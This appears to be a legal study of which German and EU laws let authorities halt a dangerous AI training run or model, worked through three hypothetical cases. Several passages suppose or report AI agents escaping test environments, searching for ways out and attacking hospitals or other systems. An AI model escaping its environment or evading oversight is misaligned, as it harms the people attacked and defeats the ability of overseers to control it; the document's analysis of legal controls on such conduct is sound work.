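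Most constitutional lawyers rejected the 1989 decision, with good reason. It reverses the reservation of statute, since companies may normally do whatever no law forbids. The case was also a challenge by neighbours to a permit Hoechst already had, so the decision gave officials no power to close businesses on their own initiative. An official could cite it to show that courts have taken the dangers of a new technology seriously, but could not use it as the legal basis for an order.

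### Emissions and emergency generators

The Federal Immission Control Act (Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz) protects people and the environment from air pollution, noise, heat, radiation and similar effects. Section 20 lets the authority close an installation that needs a permit if, for example, the operator disobeys certain binding requirements. It generally requires the authority to close such an installation if it runs without a permit. Under Section 25, if harmful emissions from an installation that needs no permit endanger life, health or important property, the authority should prohibit its operation to the extent that it cannot protect the public in another way.

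These powers can apply to a data centre because it keeps diesel generators for power cuts. The generators on a large site often exceed 50 megawatts of combined thermal capacity, and then they need a permit. If the developer in Case A had installed them without one, the authority would normally have to shut them down. The training run would continue on grid electricity, without a backup. The operator might pause it to avoid losing work in a power cut, but the order would not require this.

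An official might try to go further with section 5, under which installations that need a permit must not cause harmful environmental effects or "sonstige Gefahren" (other dangers). A court would probably reject an attempt to apply this phrase to a cyberattack launched from the building. The words alone could cover one, but in context they refer to physical dangers from the installation, such as fires and explosions. The installation with the permit would also usually be the generators rather than the computers.

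An authority could abuse this power. Suppose it has tolerated a missing document for years at three data centres used by banks, then shuts down the generators at a fourth because a developer trains a frontier model there. The missing document may be a real breach, but the unequal treatment would suggest that emissions were not the reason, and the developer could also rely on Article 3(1) of the Basic Law. If the authority inspected all four sites and set the same deadline for each, its order would be much harder to challenge.

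### Single transactions with foreign countries

Foreign-trade law is more promising. Section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz) lets the Federal Government restrict a particular transaction or act in dealings with foreign countries, or order someone to take a particular step. The measure must avert a specific danger in the individual case to an interest listed in section 4, such as Germany's essential security interests or its public order and security. It lapses after six months unless a regulation continues it.

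In April 2022, before section 17 of the Energy Security Act existed, the economics ministry used section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act to put Gazprom Germania, a German subsidiary of the Russian gas company, under the control of the Federal Network Agency. Section 6 can therefore be used to put a company under state control as well as to stop a single shipment at the border. The order is a weaker precedent than the Rosneft judgment because the Federal Administrative Court did not rule on it in that case.

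Dealings with foreign countries include services, so the wording covers the US company in Case B when it sells German customers access to its model. It also covers the company's contracts with German partner firms. If there were strong evidence that the service was helping attackers break into German hospitals, the ministry could plausibly forbid a German partner from reselling it. Protecting hospitals from such attacks is a matter of public security, so the objection about a foreign purpose is much weaker here than under the other statutes.

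EU law, however, accepts public security as a reason for restrictions only if the threat is genuine and serious enough to affect a fundamental interest of society, so general concern about powerful models would not be enough. The Foreign Trade Act also allows restrictions on existing contracts only if the restriction's purpose would otherwise be in considerable danger. An order cutting off every German user would look less like an intervention in an individual case, and one short provision might not be a sufficient basis for it under the essential-matters doctrine. The EU is also largely responsible for trade with non-EU countries, and its rules for general-purpose AI models could prevent a national ministry from acting against the same risk.

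In Case A, officials could use section 6 to stop the developer from sending a dangerous model to a customer abroad. They could not use it to stop training inside Germany merely because the chips came from Taiwan or an investor lives in California. The danger has to arise from the foreign dealings, and an official who used an incidental link like these to stop the training would be abusing the power. An official would also be abusing it by citing AI safety in an order that was really meant to put pressure on the US government in a tariff dispute.

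### Electricity rationing

Cutting the electricity supply looks like the simplest way to stop a large training run, which needs a great deal of power. Section 1 of the Energy Security Act allows the government to regulate the distribution and use of electricity to meet vital needs. In the Rosneft judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht pointed out that this section has a stricter condition than section 17, because the energy supply itself must be endangered or disturbed. A threat to its future security is not enough. As under the 2004 defence ordinance, rationing is also allowed only where market measures would be insufficient.

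In a real electricity shortage, the authorities could limit a data centre's consumption or cut it off, and its generators could power it only until their fuel ran out. The authorities could also consider what the electricity is for. Hospitals and waterworks come first, and a training run that could wait a month could reasonably be among the first to be disconnected. But as with wartime rationing, the authorities could not consider the model's danger, and choosing between two otherwise similar data centres on that ground would be an abuse of discretion.

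The legal power exists only during a shortage, so it cannot be misused at other times. Grid operators have a separate duty under the Energy Industry Act (Energiewirtschaftsgesetz) to keep the network stable, and they may disconnect consumers in an emergency. They are companies responsible for voltage and frequency, and a minister could not ask them to disconnect a customer because of the AI it was training.

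### The three cases under these statutes

In Case A, officials could close a laboratory with inadequate safety measures or shut down generators that lack a permit, and the economics ministry might block the transfer of a dangerous model to a foreign customer. None of these orders would stop the training. A power shortage could interrupt it, but the developer could resume as soon as the supply recovered.

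Case B is the first in which an ordinary statute comes close to supporting a halt order. If the ministry had evidence of a specific and serious danger, section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act could allow it to restrict the US company's dealings with German partners for up to six months. An order limited to one reseller or one dangerous function would be easier to defend than an order covering the whole service, and either would still have to be compatible with EU law.

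In Case C, section 6 covers the hosting contract only if the customer renting the servers is abroad, because the contract is then a dealing with a foreign country. The ministry could plausibly order the German hosting firm to suspend such a contract while the agents are attacking other systems. It could not use section 6 to suspend a contract with a customer in Germany, even if the terms and the damage were the same.

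## What the EU AI Act and Germany's 2026 implementing law allow

Laws on emissions, genetic engineering and foreign trade apply to an AI developer only through its generators, laboratories or foreign contracts. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates the AI itself. As an EU regulation, it can be the statutory basis for an order, and it expressly allows authorities to take AI off the market.

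The Act treats AI systems and models separately. An AI system is a finished application, such as a chatbot. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can perform many different tasks, such as the language model that writes the chatbot's answers. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. In Cases A, B and C the danger comes mainly from the model, so the Commission usually has the strongest power.

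### The German authorities and their powers

Germany's AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, known as KI-MIG, is the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It dates from 22 July 2026 and has applied since 29 July, according to the trade newsletter *Neues KI-Gesetz schafft klare Zuständigkeiten*. Section 1 limits it to AI systems because, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), only the Commission may supervise and enforce the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, a task it has given to its AI Office. The German parliament could not have given this task to a German authority, because EU law takes precedence over a German statute.

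Section 2 makes the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority unless another body is responsible. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks and insurers use directly for their regulated business. Land authorities supervise the AI systems of the Länder's own public bodies and much of the media's use of AI. An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency, which takes no instructions, supervises high-risk systems for the police, border control and the courts. The authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices also supervise the AI in them.

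The Bundesrat objected to that last rule in an opinion that the Bundesregierung (2026) forwarded to the Bundestag. To avoid duplicate structures, the Bundesrat asked for the product cases to go to the Federal Network Agency as well. The Bundestag kept the rule but added a federal-Länder committee to coordinate the authorities, as its digital committee had recommended (Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026)). The Federal Network Agency also runs a coordination centre, which can only advise the other authorities. If one faulty model is running in a bank, an insulin pump and a police database, at least three authorities may have to issue their own orders.

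Section 11 gives the authorities their powers, most of which come from the AI Act and from Articles 14(4), 14(5) and 16 of the EU Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which covers products from toys to lifts. Under these articles, officials can demand documents, enter business premises, and test or reverse-engineer a product. They can require a company to end a breach or eliminate a risk, and if it fails, they can prohibit or restrict the product or order its withdrawal or recall. As a last resort against a serious risk, they can have internet companies block access to a website through which customers reach the product.

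KI-MIG also lets officials inspect a system remotely through its programming interface and bring in outside specialists. They will need the specialists, since the federal government planned only 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency for the whole Act and conceded that nobody could follow its general requirements for AI without external expertise. Officials may enter premises outside business hours only to prevent urgent dangers.

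### From suspicion to ban

Suppose a company in Munich sells a companion chatbot built on a US developer's model, and the chatbot manipulates lonely users into harming themselves. Because the Munich company did not develop the model, the Federal Network Agency can act against the chatbot under Article 79 of the AI Act.

The Agency first needs sufficient reason to think that the chatbot presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then evaluate whether the chatbot complies with the Act, with no fixed deadline. If it finds a breach, it must require the company without undue delay to correct the fault, withdraw the chatbot or recall it. Withdrawal stops the company from supplying new customers. Recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, which for an online service means switching it off.

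The Agency sets the deadline for these corrections. The maximum is 15 working days, so it could demand action within a day. The Agency must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment before it acts, but it may skip this step if the danger makes the order too urgent to wait.

If the company does not do enough by the deadline, the Agency must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the chatbot on the German market, withdraw it or recall it. As in the Biblis case, a lawsuit would normally suspend the order unless the Agency had ordered immediate enforcement. The Agency must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which it does through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health under section 7 of KI-MIG.

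The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and the other national authorities must take appropriate measures against the chatbot in their own markets. If anyone objects, Article 81 requires the Commission to decide within six months of the notification. If it approves the ban, every member state must act on it, and if it rejects the ban, Germany must lift it. For practices that Article 5 prohibits, which include harmful manipulation like that in this example, the periods are 30 and 60 days. Germany's ban can take effect without waiting for these periods to end.

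This procedure is fast enough for many emergencies, but it requires a breach of the Act, and a case against a frontier developer usually fails on that requirement. According to the German federal government, market surveillance covers the prohibited practices, the rules for high-risk systems and the transparency duties. The prohibited practices include social scoring and certain uses of biometric data. The transparency duties require, for example, that people know when they are talking to a machine. A chatbot that helps attackers break into a hospital network may comply with all of these rules.

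The high-risk rules would be the most promising, but most of them do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which gives the Agency a new reason to act against some image generators but not against a model that is dangerous in other ways.

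Article 80 deals with companies that avoid the high-risk rules by classifying their systems as harmless. If the Agency has sufficient reason to doubt the classification, it can examine the system, require the provider to comply with those rules, and restrict the system if the provider does not. This will be useful against, for example, a recruitment tool whose provider claims it only sorts letters. But a general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because a customer might misuse it for an attack.

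### When a system complies but is still dangerous

Article 82 applies to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another protected public interest. The authority must require the operator to remove the risk and can set whatever deadline it considers appropriate. It must immediately inform the Commission, which then decides whether the national measure is justified. For example, a program that controls part of a power grid might pass every test but later shut down substations in unusual weather. The authority could require the operator to disconnect it until the developer had fixed the fault.

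But Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so the authority cannot use it against an ordinary chatbot or coding agent. Until December 2027, the operator of the grid program can also argue that no system counts as high-risk while the high-risk rules are suspended. The authority could reply that Article 82 is already in force and protects the public even where a company has no obligations it could breach. That reply fits the article's purpose, but it is untested and would be a weak legal basis for the first halt order.

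Authorities could also rely on Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires measures against a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of its users, even if it meets all the technical rules. Section 11 of KI-MIG refers to this article without limiting it to high-risk systems, so an official could use it against a chatbot that gives its users lethal medical advice. The argument is reasonable for that chatbot but weak for a model that helps cyberattackers, because the article protects users and the victims of a cyberattack are usually other people. More specific EU law also takes precedence over the Regulation on the same aspect of enforcement, so in both cases the developer would say that Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act already settle when authorities may act.

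### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those among the most capable that could seriously affect public health, public security or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

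Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, and that it reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026.

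This is the closest thing to a halt order for a frontier model in any law that applies in Germany. The wording gives the Commission latitude because it expressly requires a serious concern after an evaluation only for risk reduction, while withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still be unwise to skip the evaluation, because a withdrawal affects the provider more than most safety measures do, and the provider could challenge it before the EU courts as disproportionate.

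This power covers only a model's availability on the market, so a provider that had withdrawn its model could continue training a successor. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to order interim measures against a model, although the Digital Services Act allows it to order them against very large online platforms. In an emergency, the Commission would have to complete the evaluation very quickly or rely on the provider to cooperate.

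Germany can ask the Commission to act but cannot compel it. Under Article 88(2), the Federal Network Agency may ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help the Agency do its own work. If the Agency is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Germany also has a seat on the European AI Board, which the Commission must consult before it evaluates a model. The Agency can send the Commission evidence from German incidents without any special procedure.

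The most formal warning under the Act is a qualified alert, which its scientific panel of independent experts can issue under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level. KI-MIG lets German authorities consult the panel's experts, but they cannot order an alert, because the panel takes no instructions. A minister who wants a dangerous US model off the market should therefore prepare a technical report for the AI Office and the panel, with logs and test results, because a letter that only expresses concern would give them little to act on.

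### Systems built on the developer's own model

Many frontier developers sell both a model and a chatbot built on it. The Commission supervises the model. Where the same company developed both, Article 75 of the original Act already gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot, so the Federal Network Agency may not be able to ban the chatbot even though it is an AI system rather than a model.

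The Omnibus negotiations were about making this power exclusive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that it alone be responsible for such systems, except those in regulated products. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted national authorities to keep responsibility for systems in fields such as law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance. A general chatbot or coding agent belongs to none of these fields, so under either version the Agency would have to leave it to the Commission. An order from the Agency would be unlawful for lack of jurisdiction, even if the chatbot clearly breached the Act.

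The Agency can still act against German companies that build products on another company's model. If the US developer refused to change a dangerous model, the Agency could ban the Munich companion chatbot for the chatbot's own breach. It could not ban other German products merely because they ran on the same model.

### Research before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. The Act therefore does not cover a training run, however powerful the model may become. The exclusion is meant to protect research, and it suits a law that regulates products, since most products cannot hurt the public before they leave the laboratory. That assumption is much weaker for a model that could escape during training.

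Despite the exclusion, the duties for models with systemic risk support the view that the Commission may ask questions early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development. These provisions do not support an order to stop training, because Article 93 covers restricting a model's availability on the market or withdrawing it, and a model in training is not yet on the market.

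Internal use is more uncertain. Under the Act, a company also puts a system into service when it first uses the system itself in the EU for its intended purpose. If the developer in Case A finished its model and let it run the company's own data centre, the developer could no longer call all its work research. The Act would then apply to the system, but the authority could still act only if there was a breach or the system was high-risk.

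The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Section 14 of KI-MIG requires a company to submit a plan before it tests a high-risk system in such conditions, and if the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. Under Article 76 of the Act, the authority can suspend or end such a test after a serious incident. This power can stop an unreleased system, but it applies only to planned trials of high-risk systems outside the laboratory. Agents that break out of an isolated evaluation, as in Case C, reach the real world by accident, and it would be hard to argue that this is a real-world test.

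The Act also does not apply to systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Federal Network Agency therefore has no authority over an AI system built only for the German armed forces. A developer that also sells the system to hospitals cannot use this exemption for the civilian version.

### Does EU law block other German powers?

If the AI Act does not allow a halt order, officials might turn to German police law or foreign-trade law. The developer will then argue that the Act already sets out when authorities may restrict AI and that Germany cannot add reasons of its own.

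This argument has strong support in the Act. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting "the development, marketing and use of AI systems, unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The EU adopted it mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Once such rules exist, Article 114(5) lets a member state introduce stricter ones only on narrow grounds concerning the environment or the working environment, and only if the Commission approves. The procedure in Articles 79 to 82 also appears to cover emergencies fully, since it lets a national authority ban a dangerous system at once and has the EU check the ban afterwards. That check would be pointless if every police force could act under its own law instead.

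The European Court of Justice has ruled similarly on other products. In Hedley Lomas (1996), Britain had refused to license the export of live sheep to Spain because it believed Spanish slaughterhouses were breaking EU welfare rules. The Court held that Britain could not rely on the treaty's exception for protecting animals, because a directive had already harmonised the rules on the matter. By analogy, Germany could not ban a chatbot simply because it thought the Commission was too lenient with the provider.

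Officials will probably point first to section 11(1) of KI-MIG, which says that the market surveillance authorities' powers under other provisions remain unaffected ("Die Befugnisse der Marktüberwachungsbehörden aufgrund anderer Vorschriften bleiben unberührt"). This helps them less than it seems to, because it preserves the powers of those authorities, such as BaFin's powers under banking law, and does not mention the police. It also creates no new power, and no German statute could revive a power that EU law had displaced.

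Germany's better arguments rest on the Act's own limits. Training is outside the Act's scope, so it is hard to see how the Act could have harmonised the rules for stopping a training run. The developer can answer that the recital mentions "development" and that the EU deliberately left research free. But the recital concerns restrictions on AI systems, and recitals cannot extend a regulation beyond the scope set by its articles. Germany would still have to respect the treaty freedoms and meet the same public-security test that limits orders under the Foreign Trade Act.

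The Act also regulates products, while police law deals with particular dangers. Police can stop a car that has EU type approval when its driver is fleeing a bank robbery, without interfering with the internal market for cars. The Bundesregierung describes the AI Act as essentially product regulation, and it based KI-MIG on the Federation's power over economic matters. Article 88 makes the Commission's power exclusive only for enforcing the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and an order to disconnect a server that is attacking a waterworks enforces a different rule.

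The treaties give this argument some further weight. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the states' essential functions, including maintaining law and order, and leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. Under Article 2(3), the AI Act also leaves national competences over national security unaffected. But the Court of Justice does not let a government escape EU law just by invoking security. In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 case about storing communications data, it described national security as protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population. A coordinated attack on power grids could meet that description, but a general worry about next year's models would not.

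Whether an order survives probably depends on why the authority issues it. An order to stop a particular attack should survive, because the Act has no procedure for attacks in progress. An order removing a model from the German market because its capabilities are too dangerous would very likely fail, because the Act assigns that judgement to the Commission. An order to halt training falls between the two but is closer to the first, because the Act excludes training from its scope. Neither the Court of Justice nor a German court has decided the question for AI, and a German court could refer it to the Court of Justice. Any new German statute on dangerous models would raise the same problem, however precisely parliament drafted it.

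### Cases A, B and C under AI law

In Case A, neither the AI Act nor KI-MIG allows a halt order. Before release, the Federal Network Agency cannot use its powers, and the Commission has no released model to withdraw. The exclusion that protects the developer at this stage also weakens its claim that EU law blocks German police powers. If the company released the model, the Commission could act against it under Article 93, but it would be too late to stop the training run.

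The Act gives the Commission, but not German officials, a legal basis for acting in Case B. It covers providers outside the EU that offer their models or systems there, so the Commission can request that the US company restrict, withdraw or recall its model, and can fine the company if it refuses. The Federal Network Agency can supply evidence and ask the Commission to act. It can ban products that German companies have built on the model only if the products themselves break the Act. A German ban on the US service itself would probably conflict with the Commission's role. A broad order under section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act could face the same objection, which is another reason to limit such an order to a single reseller.

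In Case C, the Act does not help officials get the servers switched off, because its duties fall on companies that develop, import, distribute or use AI, and not on a firm that only rents out servers. The power to block websites does not apply either, because it covers sites through which customers reach a product, and the escaped agents are not serving customers. If the developer already sells the same model in the EU, the Commission could later restrict it, and the developer's incident report would help justify this. The police would have to use police law to issue the order to the hosting firm, and EU law would be least likely to block them in this case.

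## Police, trade and cybersecurity law

Every Land has an act that lets officials avert dangers no special statute covers. Its central provision, the general clause, is the strongest candidate for the legal basis of a halt order where the AI Act gives no power to issue one, because the clause is not limited to particular technologies. In 1994 the city of Bonn used North Rhine-Westphalia's clause against a "laserdrome", a hall where customers shot at one another with laser guns. The operator used a British company's technology and argued that EU law protected the service. The European Court of Justice let the ban stand in its 2004 Omega judgment, although other member states did not share Germany's view that such games offend human dignity.

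### The general clause in North Rhine-Westphalia

Section 14(1) of the Land's act on public order authorities (Ordnungsbehördengesetz) lets these authorities take "die notwendigen Maßnahmen" (the necessary measures) to avert "eine im einzelnen Falle bestehende Gefahr für die öffentliche Sicherheit oder Ordnung" (a danger to public safety or order that exists in the individual case). The authority is normally the town's public order office, which mostly handles matters like noise and unsafe buildings. Section 8 of the Land's police act contains an almost identical clause for the police, who act when the office cannot do so in time.

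The protected interest is easy to establish. Public safety covers life, health and property, the working of state institutions, and the legal order itself. An attack on a hospital's network threatens all of these. An official worried about an AI model would not need to rely on public order, a vaguer term for unwritten social rules, as Bonn had to.

Most disputes would be about whether a concrete danger exists. A concrete danger is a situation that is sufficiently likely to harm a protected interest soon if events take their course. Officials do not have to know who the victim will be. For example, a lorry going downhill with failing brakes endangers anyone at the bottom.

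### Danger, suspected danger and mere risk

The sliding scale from the Rosneft judgment, under which the state may act on a lower probability when the possible harm is graver, applies here too. When builders find a bomb from the Second World War, German towns evacuate thousands of people, even though the bomb has lain there for eighty years and would most likely not explode in the next week. The same probability of minor damage, such as a scratched car, would not justify any intervention.

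Courts require a minimum probability of harm, though they do not express it as a percentage. After 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia screened millions of personal records for Islamist "sleepers". In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a general threat of terrorism could not justify this. Even for the gravest harm, the court required a sufficient probability based on facts.

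A suspected danger (Gefahrenverdacht) exists when officials see signs of a danger but know they lack the facts to forecast harm. Courts then generally allow them to investigate and, if necessary, to keep things as they are in the meantime. If a building site may be contaminated, for example, the authority can stop the digging while a laboratory tests the soil. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to preserve logs, admit outside evaluators and postpone a particular experiment for a few days.

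A mere risk exists when harm is conceivable but too little is known about causes and effects to predict it. In the leading case, Lower Saxony had restricted certain dog breeds by regulation, although experts disagreed on whether breed makes a dog dangerous. In July 2002 the Federal Administrative Court held that the general power to avert dangers did not support these rules. Parliament has to decide how much uncertain risk the public should bear, because that is a political judgement.

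### Is a model in training a danger?

A letter from leading researchers warning that the next generation of models could escape human control describes a mere risk, since it names no particular model and other experts will disagree with it. As with the dogs, parliament can act on such a warning, but a public order office cannot.

To show a danger in Case A, the official needs facts about the developer. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models have already escaped during tests and broken into real organisations. Suppose the developer uses similar methods and plans to let its half-trained model practise hacking tasks next week on machines connected to the internet. Suppose its own engineers have also reported that an earlier version searched for ways out of its test environment. The official could then describe how the harm would happen, roughly when, and why the existing safeguards may not prevent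 it. On the sliding scale, a moderate probability would be enough if the model could disable hospital systems.

The developer will argue that nobody can say which computer the model would attack, or whether it would attack any. This argument is weak because police law does not require a known victim. The developer will also argue that it has fixed the faults behind the earlier escapes, and that searching for a way out is not an escape. These arguments are stronger because they concern how likely harm is, and the official has to rebut them with evidence about this model and this test environment.

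With evidence that specific, a court could reasonably find a concrete danger, or at least a suspected one. The danger would come from next week's test, so the necessary measure would be to disconnect the machines or postpone the test until an independent engineer has checked them. An order to stop the whole training run would need evidence that training itself is likely to cause harm soon, or that the developer cannot or will not separate it from the dangerous tests.

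Bavaria's police can act somewhat earlier, because Article 11a of the state's police act covers an "impending danger" (drohende Gefahr), where a person's conduct or preparations suggest serious attacks in the foreseeable future. The provision fits a suspected terrorist much better than a developer who intends no attack.

The general clause can also be relied on only for a limited time. In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a released offender in Freiburg whom the police had watched around the clock under a general clause. It accepted that the clause could temporarily support even this serious measure as a first response to an unforeseen situation, but said the legislature might have to write a specific provision if the practice continued. This reasoning could help justify a two-week halt, but not one that officials kept renewing for a year.

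### Whom officials may address, and how far their power reaches

Under sections 17 and 18 of the Ordnungsbehördengesetz, officials act first against whoever causes the danger and whoever owns or controls the thing it comes from, even if neither is at fault. The developer is responsible for its own conduct in Cases A and C. In Case C the hosting firm is probably responsible too, because the attacks come from its servers.

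The firm could object that its hardware works perfectly and that only the customer's software is dangerous. Officials could then rely on section 19, which covers people who are not responsible for the danger. It applies only if the danger is present and considerable, officials cannot avert it in time through the responsible party or by their own means, and the measure would not seriously endanger the person who has to carry it out. These conditions fit well where a host can switch off a server in minutes while the developer is still looking for its agents. The host could also claim compensation under section 39, which a responsible party normally cannot.

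Officials have discretion over whether and how to act, within the limits of proportionality. Under section 21, the authority must allow the developer to use a different measure it proposes if that measure works equally well and burdens the public no more. Under section 39, the authority owes compensation for an unlawful order even if nobody was negligent, so officials have reason to be careful.

The clause's greatest weakness against an AI company is its limited territorial reach. Under section 4, the competent office is the one in whose district the protected interests are in danger, so an office in Cologne could act to protect a Cologne hospital. But if the servers are in Frankfurt, it needs the Hessian authorities, and if they are in Virginia, no German official can switch them off. The office could still order the US company in Case B not to serve users in the Land, but the company could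 ignore the order if it had no staff or assets in Germany.

Officials have tried to get round this problem through German intermediaries. In 2002 the district government of Düsseldorf ordered dozens of internet providers to block two neo-Nazi websites hosted in the United States, and the Land's higher administrative court let the orders take effect provisionally. The district government relied on a treaty between the Länder on media services, not on the general clause. The treaty expressly allowed blocking orders when action against the author had no prospect of success.

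### Seizing the servers

Under section 43 of North Rhine-Westphalia's police act, the police may seize an object to avert a present danger. This condition is stricter than a concrete danger because the harm must have begun or be about to begin. In Case C the harm has begun, so officers could take the rented servers or seal them in place. In Case A they could not take the training cluster, except perhaps during a breakout.

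The police must return seized machines once the reason for the seizure no longer applies, such as when technicians have removed the agents. They must also consider other customers, since one physical server may run the accounts of a dentist, a school and an online shop alongside the agents. If the host can disconnect a single customer, that is a milder measure than seizing the server.

The police power to seize things covers only physical objects, because the act uses the word "Sache", which German civil law defines that way. Officers can seize a disk that holds a model but not the model itself, and a copy elsewhere will keep running. Prosecutors have a separate power to seize servers as evidence of a crime. They may keep the servers for as long as the criminal case requires, but not to stop a model they consider dangerous.

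### Prohibiting the business of an unreliable developer

Section 35 of the Trade Regulation Act (Gewerbeordnung) is a federal provision that the Länder apply to every kind of business. The authority must prohibit a business, wholly or partly, if facts show that the owner or manager is unreliable in running it and the ban is necessary to protect the public or the staff. If the business is a company, the authority considers the conduct of its managers. Most cases concern people who have not paid taxes or social security contributions.

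An owner is unreliable if their past conduct gives no assurance that they will run the business properly in future. One accident would rarely show this. A developer would be much more likely to count as unreliable if it hid two escapes from the authorities, ignored its legal duty to report them and then restarted the same test. A partial ban could forbid the developer to run autonomous agents while letting it keep its other products.

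The procedure usually takes months, which is too slow for an emergency. The authority has to collect evidence of a pattern, hear the company and normally consult the chamber of commerce, although it may skip the chamber if delay would be dangerous. To enforce a ban on an occupation while a lawsuit is pending, the authority also needs evidence that waiting for the judgment would itself endanger important interests. A banned business can normally ask to reopen only after a year.

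Section 51 is unlikely to apply to a data centre. It allows the authority to prohibit further use of any commercial installation at any time because of overriding disadvantages and dangers for the common good, as long as it compensates the owner for proven losses. A data centre is a commercial installation, and the section does not require unreliability. But it excludes installations so far as they are subject to the Federal Immission Control Act, which covers practically every fixed installation.

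An official could argue from the words "so far as" that the exclusion does not apply where the danger is unrelated to emissions. But a court would probably be reluctant to revive a provision from the age of steam engines for this purpose. Compensation for an interrupted frontier training run could also exceed what any town can pay.

### What the Federal Office for Information Security can order

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) is Germany's civilian cybersecurity agency. It works under a revised act of 2 December 2025, which gives it different powers over different companies. The act comes from the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), which implements an EU directive on cybersecurity.

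Under section 16, the BSI can order large telecoms firms to restrict, redirect or block harmful traffic, or to send commands that remove a named malicious program from infected devices. Such an order requires a considerable danger to interests such as the federal government's communications technology. Under section 17, the BSI can order providers of digital services, including hosts, to fix poor security in their services if it seriously endangers the systems of many users.

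Operators of important facilities, such as power grids and large cloud or data-centre services, must meet security standards. The BSI can order them to fix shortcomings and to take the steps needed to prevent or handle a security incident. According to the EU directive's recitals, a data centre that a company runs for its own purposes is not a data-centre service, so the cluster in Case A may fall outside this group.

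All these powers protect the security of networks and computers, so a model that might help someone design a biological virus gives the BSI no grounds to act. In Case C, the BSI could require telecoms firms to block traffic from the attacking servers if the agents threatened one of the protected interests. It could not order a well-secured host to drop a customer merely because that customer's agents were attacking somebody else.

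### The 2026 act on active cyber defence

A new act, which reached the Bundestag in June as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), goes much further. It gives the BSI, the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) powers against cyberattacks. "Active cyber defence" means these agencies may act against the systems an attack comes from, as well as protect its targets.

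The Bundestag passed the act on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, according to Reuters' *Bundestag beschließt Gesetz für aktive Abwehr von Cyberangriffen* (2026). The Bundesrat approved it eight days later, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden erhalten mehr Befugnisse bei Cyberabwehr* (2026). It then needed only the Federal President's signature and promulgation, and under the bill it enters into force the day after promulgation. The act adds the Federal Police's share of the powers to a new Federal Police Act, which took effect on 28 October, according to CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026).

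The government's bill set out these powers:

| Measure | Agency | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit the operation of an IT system that a danger comes from | BKA, Federal Police | No judge |
| Restrict, block or redirect dangerous traffic, or order telecoms firms and digital services to block or redirect it | BKA, Federal Police | No judge, but the police consult the BSI before redirecting |
| Read, delete or change attack data in the system a danger comes from | BKA, Federal Police | A judge only where the measure allows data collection from a private system without consent |
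| Order cloud, data-centre and similar firms to block or redirect traffic to a named address | BSI | No judge |

The first power, in the new section 68b of the BKA Act, is as close to a halt order as any in German law. In a single sentence, the section allows the BKA to prohibit the operation of an IT system to avert a danger coming from it. Anyone who disobeys faces a fine of up to 500,000 euros, which would hardly deter a frontier developer but could matter to a small hosting firm.

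The bill allows intrusions into private systems only if there is an urgent danger to a listed interest, such as life or the systems of many people. A court must approve an intrusion, although senior officials can authorise it themselves if delay would be dangerous. Their authorisation lapses unless the court confirms it within three days. According to Reuters, the Bundestag tightened the rules on proportionality and decided that a system counts as private if its use is in doubt. It also allowed the BKA to use the new instruments against physical dangers, for example to cut the connection to a drone or a remotely controlled bomb.

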